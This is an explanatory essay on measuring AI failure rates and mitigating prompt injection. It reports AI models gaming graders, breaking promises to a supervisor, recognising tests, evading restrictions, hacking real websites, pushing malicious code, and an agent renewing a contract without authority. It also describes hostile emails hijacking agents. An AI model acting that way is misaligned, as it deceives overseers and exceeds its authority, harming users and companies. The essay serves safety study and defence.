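If 3% of the answer key is wrong, a model whose true error rate falls from 8% to 2%, then 0.5%, then 0.1% would have measured error rates of 10.8%, 4.9%, 3.5% and 3.1%. A curve fitted to the measured rates would show a convincing floor at 3%, but that floor would come from the errors in the test. More computing power, more data and more test questions of the same quality would not remove it.

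In the robustness test that Bartoldson and colleagues used, the attack made the labels wrong for 727 of the 10,000 photographs, and these images accounted for 28% of their best network's errors. A classifier that correctly recognised every altered picture would still have a measured error rate of about 7.3% on this set. The exact rate would differ for another classifier, because the attack alters the images to suit the network it targets.

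The remedy is to have people check the answers marked wrong. This takes less work as models improve, since a rate of 3.1% on a test of 1,000 questions leaves only 31 answers to check. But it finds only the errors in the answer key that count against the model. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, perhaps because it was trained on the test, the answer is marked correct and nobody checks it. Checking a random sample of the answers marked correct would show how often this happens.

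### Failures too rare to observe

Some failures would do so much damage that even a very low rate matters. For the most critical systems, such as flight controls, Butler and Finelli consider a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, which is about 1.1 million years of running a single copy, or 114 years of running 10,000 copies at once. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system is this reliable would take three times as much running time, with no failures.

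Extrapolating from repairs doesn't avoid the problem. According to the trend Butler and Finelli fitted, the 23rd fault in their program causes about one failure in 10^14 inputs, so finding that fault alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

Developers might instead combine several protections, such as auto mode's two guards, and multiply their miss rates as if the misses were independent. Butler and Finelli discuss the same idea for separately written versions of a program, and object that nobody can confirm independence at very low failure rates. If two guards each miss one attack in a thousand, multiplying gives a joint miss rate of one in a million. To show directly that the rate is no higher, a tester would need to run about three million attacks without a joint failure, which is the kind of test the calculation was supposed to replace.

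Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a quantitative safety requirement needs a rigorous demonstration, which developers of the most critical software do not usually supply. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later called the reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also notes how difficult it is to show ultra-high reliability this way.

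Measurement can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli's figures show that testing time depends on how often a system receives inputs. Their 1.1 million years is for a system that receives ten inputs a second. If a system received one input a day and a tester could run each in a tenth of a second, the same requirement would take 1.3 years to test. An AI system that makes a few important decisions a day could therefore be easier to test than a chatbot that answers billions of questions, if someone can quickly judge whether each decision was right.

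Researchers have developed several ways to learn about rare failures of language models from smaller tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one, in which OpenAI replays earlier conversations with a new model before releasing it. In a study of GPT-5.4, the replays correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. These figures cover types of behaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Replaying earlier conversations makes the test more representative, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the method loses precision when the behaviour is very rare.

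Another method, importance sampling, makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses it to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from only 500 answers. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create a similar but less safe version. Suppose 50 of this version's 500 answers are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to write each of those 50. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 50/1,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful answers. Each estimate applies to only one prompt, so a developer also needs to know which prompts people will send.

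In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in a large deployment will be. They estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces a certain bad answer. These estimates are useful even if the model never gave that answer in the test, because a prompt with a probability of one in 1,000 is closer to causing a failure than one with a probability of one in a million. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot each score against the logarithm of how rare a score that high is. The highest scores often lie near a straight line, so the researchers fit a line through the top ten and extend it to rarer prompts.

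Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one in 10,000 probability of causing the failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 1,000 probability. If p is this probability, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. If it is multiplied by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. So the worst case can become much worse just because more people use the same model.

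When Jones and colleagues used results from 900 prompts to forecast those for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about harmful instructions were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their tests of that kind, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low 34% of the time, a bias towards caution that a developer might welcome. However, the tests had important limits. The largest deployments were only 1,000 times the size of the test, the deployment prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model.

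The method can fail badly if a deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a dangerous kind of prompt that occurs once in 100 million prompts. A test with a million prompts will probably not contain one, but a deployment with ten billion will contain about 100. They applied Jones and colleagues' method to real user prompts flagged as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

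A better forecasting formula may not solve this, because a model's behaviour on common prompts may be a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error, disallowing changes that would make a prompt more dangerous. In two artificial tasks, this reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically reduced it by a factor of about three for one small model.

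## Can deception and reward hacking be treated as a residual rate?

Forecasts of rare failures work best when a model behaves in use as it does in testing. That is a fair assumption about a model that misreads dates, but it is less safe for a model that misbehaves for a reason, because the reason may be absent during a test. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program in a racing game that steered its boat in circles to collect bonus items instead of following the track. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims other than those a model's developers or users gave it.

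Suppose a developer reports that an agent deceives its users in 0.4% of tasks. This rate can't be treated like a rate of random faults, because the agent might deceive mostly in the tasks that matter most, and less often when it is being tested. If 0.4% of a factory's bolts were faulty, an engineer could order spares and design each joint to survive a broken bolt, since the bolts would fail as often during inspections as at other times and no more often in the joints that carry the most weight. If an accountant falsified 0.4% of a company's entries, the false ones might well be the largest, and the accountant might stop falsifying them during an audit. The owners would want to know which entries were false before deciding that 0.4% was a small number.

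### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores each attempt. The score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if there are two policies (ways of behaving), π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the average total reward that a policy earns. Switching from π to π′ would then raise the score and make the real result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

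"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but no change that raises its proxy score leaves the owner worse off. Small errors in the values can also be harmless. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives each room one point is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen.

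These proxies are safe only because the robot has just eight plans. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability, and the proxy again ignores the kitchen. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else earns 0.5 points on both the proxy and the owner's score. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic 40% of the time earns 0.4 points on the proxy and 1.4 on the owner's score. Switching from the second plan to the first raises the proxy score by 0.1 but lowers the owner's by 0.9, so the proxy is now hackable.

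Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. If the robot can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, which simplifies nothing, or give them all the same score, which gives the robot nothing to learn from. This holds even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, because their action probabilities can still vary slightly. But if the list of policies is finite and at least two behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that avoids both extremes.

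A language model can vary its token probabilities almost continuously, so the negative result is probably the more relevant one. But it supports only the existence claim, because the definition of hackability counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, including pairs that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, yet a policy that did so while washing fewer dishes would make the dishwashing score hackable. They also say that a hackable proxy is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that developers had usually been able to avoid it in practice.

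*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their condition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes a threshold instead. In the formal version given in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose an existing assistant completes 80% of tasks properly, and a successor trained to maximise a proxy completes 85% and fakes a few others. By this definition the proxy is not hackable, even though the successor fakes some of its work. *Repairing Reward Functions* proves that its repaired proxies meet this looser standard, under the paper's assumptions. Whether reward hacking is avoidable therefore depends partly on the definition, and neither definition implies a minimum rate.

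### Checking a property and building it in

A developer might inspect the finished system instead of perfecting the score. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proves that no program can do this for every system. The paper represents the desired behaviour by a judge, a program that reads an input and an output and returns "true" or "false". By Rice's theorem, no verifier can determine, for every AI model, whether the judge would approve the model's output on every input. Limiting the length of inputs makes the question decidable, as limiting outputs does for guards, but there would still be far too many inputs to try.

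Melo and colleagues answer their own theorem by arguing that a developer doesn't have to check arbitrary systems. The developer can start with parts that provably have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, so that every resulting system has the property too. Their simplest example is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Without constraints, it might output 1.3, which is not a probability. A final step that limits every output to the range from 0 to 1 prevents this for all inputs, without anyone having to analyse the network.

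The same method works with a judge. The system runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a preset one that the judge accepts. This requires a model that always finishes. An agent that runs a model in a loop might never finish, and approving each output separately guarantees nothing about the whole sequence of actions. Melo and colleagues therefore want designers to build in a limit on the number of steps.

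The hard part is writing the judge. A program can check a probability by comparing two numbers, but it can't recognise a lie without information about what is true. The sentence "all tests passed" looks the same whether or not anyone ran the tests. In this narrow case, a designer can give the judge the test log and have it block any claim of success that the log contradicts. Nobody has written a suitable judge for honesty in general, but the undecidability theorem doesn't show that it can't be done.

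### A rate that depends on what the model believes

Neither proof gives a failure rate, so developers have to measure one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research show how the result can depend on what the model believes about its grader. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that follows its developers' intentions, because the two act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

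The researchers separated them by changing the models' beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on large collections of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one collection, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool in a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

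The models were unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise, in about 300 trials per condition.

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A developer who ran this test only on models that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have seen the rate of broken promises fall from 24% to 9%, and might have concluded that training had made the model more honest. When models believed the grader wanted the task finished at all costs, the rate more than doubled. The uses D in the notation for floors would therefore have to include the model's beliefs about who is scoring it. If a tenth of real tasks led the late version to believe that the grader wanted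 the task finished at all costs, and the rest led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, it would break about 17% of its promises, almost twice the 9% the developer measured.

A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, produced the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, the late version followed the grader more than the early one, but the increase was clear in only two of the four main tests and mixed in the others. Training a model specifically to reward-hack also made it more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, but for Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. These results show that a model can have a low rate in one test and a very high rate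 in the same task when it holds a different belief, though they don't give a rate for any released product.

Training against deception may run into the same problem. If a model learns only that graders punish lies in certain settings, it may still lie in others. Højmark and colleagues see preliminary support for this in the 2025 anti-scheming study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, where the training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

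Newer models also recognise tests more often. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, in its written reasoning, that it might be under evaluation. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that this made its tests much less informative. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment results. Running more trials does not solve this problem, because trials that the model recognises as tests only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when it recognises a test.

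### Equal averages, unequal risks

An average failure rate can mislead even when it is correct. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 0.4% chance of deceiving someone on any given day. The copies might fail independently, or they might all react the same way to a shared trigger, such as a new instruction sent to all of them.

| | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
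| Average number of failures per day | 4 | 4 |
| Days without any failure | 1.8% | 99.6% |
| Days with 20 or more failures | About 1 in 100 million | 1 in 250 |
| Chance that most of three copies fail together | 0.005% | 0.4% |

If the copies fail independently, the company sees about four incidents a day and can plan for them much as it plans for breakages. If they fail together, nothing happens for months and then all 1,000 copies fail at once, so a 100-day trial would have a 67% chance of recording no failures. Having three copies vote on each decision makes independent failures about 80 times rarer but doesn't reduce shared ones. Real deployments probably fall between these cases, but assuming independence would be unwise because copies of one model have the same weights.

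Failures can also concentrate where the stakes are high. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 payments, ten of $1 million each and the rest of $100 each. It deceives someone in 40 of them, or 0.4%, and each deception loses the full payment. If the failures fall at random, the expected loss is about $44,000. If they include all ten large payments, the loss is just over $10 million.

How often a model misbehaves can depend on its circumstances. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions during internal use. These attempts were most common when the model lacked credentials or a service was down, so the average understates their frequency in those conditions. *Section 4a* also reports that an earlier assessment missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only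 during monitored internal use.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looks directly at high-stakes cases, using simulations in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. Because the researchers chose the situations, the results cannot be used to estimate the average failure rate in ordinary work, but they can show a developer where an average might hide serious failures.

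One real incident can also matter more than thousands of small ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 made an extensive effort to publish malicious code on PyPI, the site that supplies most Python software packages. The model wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the record to make this evidence clearer and ran it again, the model still took offensive actions. An average over all tasks would give this incident the same weight as a false claim to have run a unit test.

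### Misbehaviour that developers can count

These objections apply to using a single average as a measure of risk, but counting can still be useful. If people can recognise a known kind of misbehaviour, developers can count how often it occurs in specified situations and try to reduce it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do this for ten failures, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and prompt injection. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model, tried them and shared the results. Each method was allowed about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents' score was based on the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each of three to five tests:

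(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

The researchers combined these shares in a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method could not score well by improving on one test and ignoring another. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Human researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and on those seven the agents' best method beat the best human one. However, the 28 researchers, unlike the agents, could not revise their ideas after seeing results. These findings suggest that the failures can still be reduced.

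The improvements were far from complete. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, the full system of agents achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement. On a single test, closing 29% of the gap to a perfect score would raise a score of 60% to about 72%. In a separate experiment, an early version of Opus 4.8 trained on data created by Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

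A monitor caught the agents themselves reward hacking in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. The researchers excluded these attempts. The 2.4% figure is a useful residual rate because it refers to a stated task and a listed set of behaviours, but it includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised.

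Developers now publish similar counts from their own internal use. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Each time, the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 1,000 attempts in ten million completions. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

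OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. Fewer flags could therefore mean that Astra misbehaves less, or that the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour. To tell these apart, a developer would need to know what share of misbehaviour the monitor catches in each model. If it caught 80% in Sol and 40% in Astra, Astra could misbehave as often as Sol and still get half as many flags.

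Chen and colleagues acknowledge two limits. They didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training during which Højmark and colleagues saw reward-seeking increase. Their method also offers little help with failures that are unknown or too rare to measure, because the agents work by improving a measured score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that automated research could contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss, leaving developers falsely confident that a model is safe.

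### Known and unknown misalignment

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 separates misbehaviour Anthropic knows about from misbehaviour it might have missed. The report was published on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes and paraphrases its main definitions. Under these, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (the document that sets out how Claude should behave). Such a computation need not be observable, so misalignment could exist even if there were no visible incidents.

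Misalignment of a given form and degree is known if there is reason to think it probably exists. It is pervasive if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent if it occurs only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. It is severe if it could contribute to one of the catastrophic outcomes that Anthropic analyses. Anthropic judges the three resulting categories as follows.

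| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would Anthropic prevent the catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

For each category, the risk is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that remains after mitigation.

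Anthropic concluded that these judgements implied a very low risk, but rated it "low" because it was uncertain about them. The misalignment that developers already count belongs in the first row. The second and third rows have no incidents to count, so Anthropic has to argue from how it trains its models, how earlier models behaved and what its tests would probably have caught. Much of the argument depends on the claim that current models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving without leaving signs that monitors can detect. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

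thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice every important failure. In one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Three in 141,006 is about 0.002%, a tiny average, and Anthropic discovered the incidents only in a later review. thezvi also objects to treating context-dependent misalignment as less dangerous, because the context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it.

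A further objection concerns the middle row. If pervasive misalignment had escaped detection, thezvi argues, Anthropic probably wouldn't have prevented its effects. The formula multiplies three estimates, but they may be related. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such misalignment exists, and Anthropic expects to prevent 80% of the harm. The expected loss is then 0.2% of the full harm. But if the misalignment exists only where detection has already failed, and mitigation depends on detection, Anthropic might prevent almost none of the harm, and the expected loss would be close to 1%. Multiplying the estimates is valid in both cases, as long as the mitigation estimate describes what Anthropic could prevent after its tests had missed the problem.

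## How do deployment and monitoring change once a failure is accepted?

Anthropic's risk formula includes the share of harm that remains after mitigation, which matters most when nobody expects to eliminate the failure. A company that expects prompt injection to persist can still make successful attacks rarer and limit the damage from each one, as companies do with malware.

Suppose a company gives an email agent to 4,000 employees, who each receive 250 items a day, counting messages, invitations and attachments. The agent therefore reads a million items a day. If one item in 10,000 is hostile and 0.5% of hostile items hijack the agent, the expected number of hijackings is

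1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.005 = 0.5 a day,

or about 183 a year. These figures are invented, although 0.5% is close to the rate per attempt that Anthropic measured for Opus 5 without safeguards in its computer-use test. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that even a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". For this agent, 1% would mean 365 hijackings a year.

The company can change any of the numbers in the calculation, as well as what a hijacked agent can do. The table assumes an average loss of $10,000 per hijacking and shows the effect of one change at a time.

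| Change | Hijackings a year | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 183 | $1.8 million |
| A better model halves the success rate | 91 | $0.9 million |
| The agent reads only mail from known contacts, which removes 90% of hostile items | 18 | $0.18 million |
| Employees approve each outgoing message and stop 80% of the harmful ones | 183 | $0.37 million |
| The agent loses access to old mail and files, which cuts the average loss to $500 | 183 | $0.09 million |

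The last two changes don't prevent any hijackings, but each saves more than halving the success rate does. Combining the last change with the restriction to known contacts would cut the annual loss to about $9,000 if their effects were independent. They may not be, because a message from a contact's stolen account could be unusually convincing and ask for more valuable things.

The calculation also treats the hostile share as fixed, but attackers choose how much to send. Once one attacker finds a text that works reliably, others can copy it, and a year's worth of hijackings might happen in an afternoon.

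### Cutting the agent's privileges

David C advises designers to assume that a prompt injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the language model's tools. He therefore wants them to focus on safeguards that limit the system's actions and contain no language model, instead of only trying to keep hostile text out.

He recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a language model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can email an employee but can't search the employee's inbox or write in the employee's name, so the email agent can't do either while it is reading a stranger's message. It can still summarise the message, and the stranger can make that summary misleading.

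The drop in privileges has to last as long as the stranger's text stays in the prompt. If the agent regained its tools sooner, it could still follow an instruction it had read earlier. The rule also gives little protection against mail from a colleague's stolen account, because the agent would have the colleague's privileges. It also prevents some useful work. For example, an employee might ask the agent to find the information a sender wants in recent messages and reply with it. The agent cannot do this with the sender's privileges if the sender has no right to read those messages.

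### Fixing the plan before reading

A designer can keep more of the agent's usefulness by having it decide what to do before it reads anything from outside. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The assistant writes a short program, which ordinary software then runs. The program reads the calendar, has a second language model without tools format the entries, and emails the result to John Doe's address.

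CaMeL, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates control (which tools run, and in what order) from data (the text those tools handle). The program that calls the tools is complete before any model sees a hostile calendar entry, so the entry cannot add a step to it. Like the guarantee of a parameterised query, this guarantee covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. The program also makes explicit where each piece of text comes from and which tool receives it, so ordinary software can enforce rules about where text may go. For example, it could refuse to send text from the inbox to an address that appeared only in a stranger's email.

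Fixing the program's steps in advance does not protect the text it produces. A hostile calendar entry can still change what the email to John Doe says. The approach would have stopped the resignation letter, since a request for an out-of-office reply doesn't require an email to the chief executive. But if the program let a model use recent mail to draft the reply, the planted email could add the resignation to the out-of-office message sent to everyone who writes.

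Planning in advance makes an agent less useful for tasks whose next step depends on what it finds. Such an agent can't read the inbox and then "take whatever action is needed", an instruction OpenAI already advises users not to give. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness, because its choice of actions should seldom depend on a stranger's text. Its plan does have to be flexible enough to handle requests such as "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation", where the number of recipients is unknown at the start. The researchers expect a larger loss for an agent that answers questions from a database, since it could no longer look at the results and judge whether they answer the question.

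CaMeL is an example of one of six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six follow the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Design | What the agent cannot do | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | See the results of the actions it picks from a fixed list | Influence the choice, by getting text into the user's request |
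| Plan, then execute | Add actions after reading outside text | Change the content of a planned email, and sometimes its recipient |
| Map-reduce | Pass on more than a restricted answer, such as yes or no, about each document | Get a document wrongly classified |
| Dual model | Let the model that controls the tools read outside text | Corrupt a draft written by the model without tools |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | Depart from a program written in advance | Change the text that the program handles |
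| Context minimisation | Refer back to the user's request when composing the answer | Attack through retrieved documents |

Map-reduce gives the strongest protection when a task can be split into small questions. Suppose the email agent has to find this month's invoices and forward them to the accounts department. A separate copy of the model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could still trick the model into forwarding a hostile file, but they could also get a file forwarded by sending a real invoice.

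The dual-model design suits replies to email. A model without tools reads the email and drafts a reply, and the model with tools refers to the draft by a label without seeing its text. Ordinary software replaces the label with the draft when the reply is sent. An attacker's instructions in the email never reach the model that controls the tools, but the model writing the draft still reads them and might hide confidential information in the reply using invisible characters.

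Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept these limits on what an agent can do because they think general-purpose agents that depend on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. Their remedy is to redesign the software around the model and leave the model as it is.

### Two properties out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a developer can apply without choosing an architecture. An agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

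- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties in one session, before it restarts with an empty prompt, should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta says the rule applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, so a company can adopt it without deciding whether the failure is permanent.

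An email agent naturally has all three properties. An attacker could use a spam message to make the agent collect private mail and forward it to them, which requires the agent to read the spam (A), search the inbox (B) and send a message (C). Removing any one of these stops the attack. The agent could read only mail from trusted senders, work without private data, or send messages to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft.

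Each version leaves some risks. Trusted senders sometimes lose control of their accounts, so an agent that reads only their messages can still receive an attack. An agent without private data can still send spam, which Meta lists among the problems the rule doesn't address. Restricting recipients prevents leaks to outsiders, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked assistant could ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. The rule also doesn't protect the user from false information in a summary or from the agent's own mistakes.

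OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example of such a mistake. An agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep working. Software that checked only the supplier and the payment limit could let the renewal through, even though nobody had authorised the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task and requiring an independent check before any new commitment. The same check would help if an attacker asked for the renewal.

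### When people approve by habit

Several of these designs fall back on human approval, but Meta cautions that users may blindly confirm warnings, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worry that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. The rarity of attacks supports both concerns. Suppose each of the 4,000 employees approves 50 outgoing messages a day, and every hijacking produces one harmful draft. One request in 400,000 would be harmful. An average employee would see one every 8,000 days, or about 22 years, so approving every message unread would almost always be the right decision.

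Asking for approval less often would help. If the agent needed approval only for messages to addresses the company had never written to, and these were 1% of all messages, each employee would see one request every two days. If all the harmful drafts went to such addresses, one request in 4,000 would be harmful. The employee would still see a harmful one only every 22 years, but would have time to read each request properly. However, any harmful messages to colleagues would go out without approval.

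OpenAI advises that approval requests show the proposed effect, the data involved and the destination, since reviewers learn little from the name of a familiar service. Even then, a careful reviewer cannot see hidden characters in a draft, and a long message is harder to check through a voice assistant than on a screen. Approval also comes too late to prevent some harms. If the agent has already read a confidential file and can disclose it by another route, refusing to send the email does not keep the file confidential.

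Meta gives no measurement of how often people approve without looking, but a company could make its own by planting 50 harmless imitations of hijacked drafts and counting how many its employees stop. If they stopped 30, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% range of about 46% to 72%. About 50 to 98 of the 183 hijackings a year would then get past them. The objection therefore holds against approval as the only barrier for routine messages. It is weaker against approval of a few unusual actions, especially when a fixed rule has already blocked the worst ones. A rule that stops the agent from emailing payroll data outside the company doesn't become less reliable with repetition.

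### Logs and early signs

Even good controls let some attacks through, so the company needs to know when they do. David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including everything the model reads and writes and its use of tools. He points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. If the email agent suddenly tries to open folders it has no permission to read, someone may be testing instructions on it. However, an attacker who has already practised on a private copy of the product may not cause any failed calls.

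OpenAI gives a minimum list for each action:

- who started the task, which agent carried it out, and what the task was
- the relevant context and policy
- the tool's action and its destination
- any approvals, and any decision to allow or block the action
- the result and its material effect.

The last two items let an investigator distinguish an attack that the controls blocked from one that caused harm. OpenAI is more reluctant than David C to store full text, because prompts may contain private information. For an email agent, full logging does conflict with privacy, since the complete log would be a second copy of everyone's mail and a valuable target for attackers.

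A log also has to include the right systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first review, which uncovered the three hacking incidents, missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set in August, seven months after it happened. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

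### When a count should raise an alarm

If a company expects some hijackings, one hijacking is no longer a sign that something has changed. It needs to know how many would be unusual. When events occur independently at a steady average rate of m per week, the number in a given week follows the Poisson distribution:

P(exactly k events) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The email agent is hijacked 3.5 times a week on average. The chance of nine or more hijackings in a week is about 1%, so an alarm set at nine would go off by chance roughly once every two years. But it would often miss a real change. If the rate doubled to seven a week, the count would reach nine in only 27% of weeks, so the alarm would take almost four weeks to sound on average. If the rate quadrupled, it would sound in 94% of weeks. These figures also depend on the company discovering every hijacking.

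Failed tool calls are more common, so counting them makes smaller changes detectable. Suppose the agent's permission checks refuse an average of 200 calls a day, mostly because of innocent mistakes. If the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, its standard deviation is the square root of the average, or about 14. An alarm set at 243, three standard deviations above the average, would go off by chance about once every year and a half. If attacks raised the average by a quarter, to 250, the alarm would go off on about two days in three.

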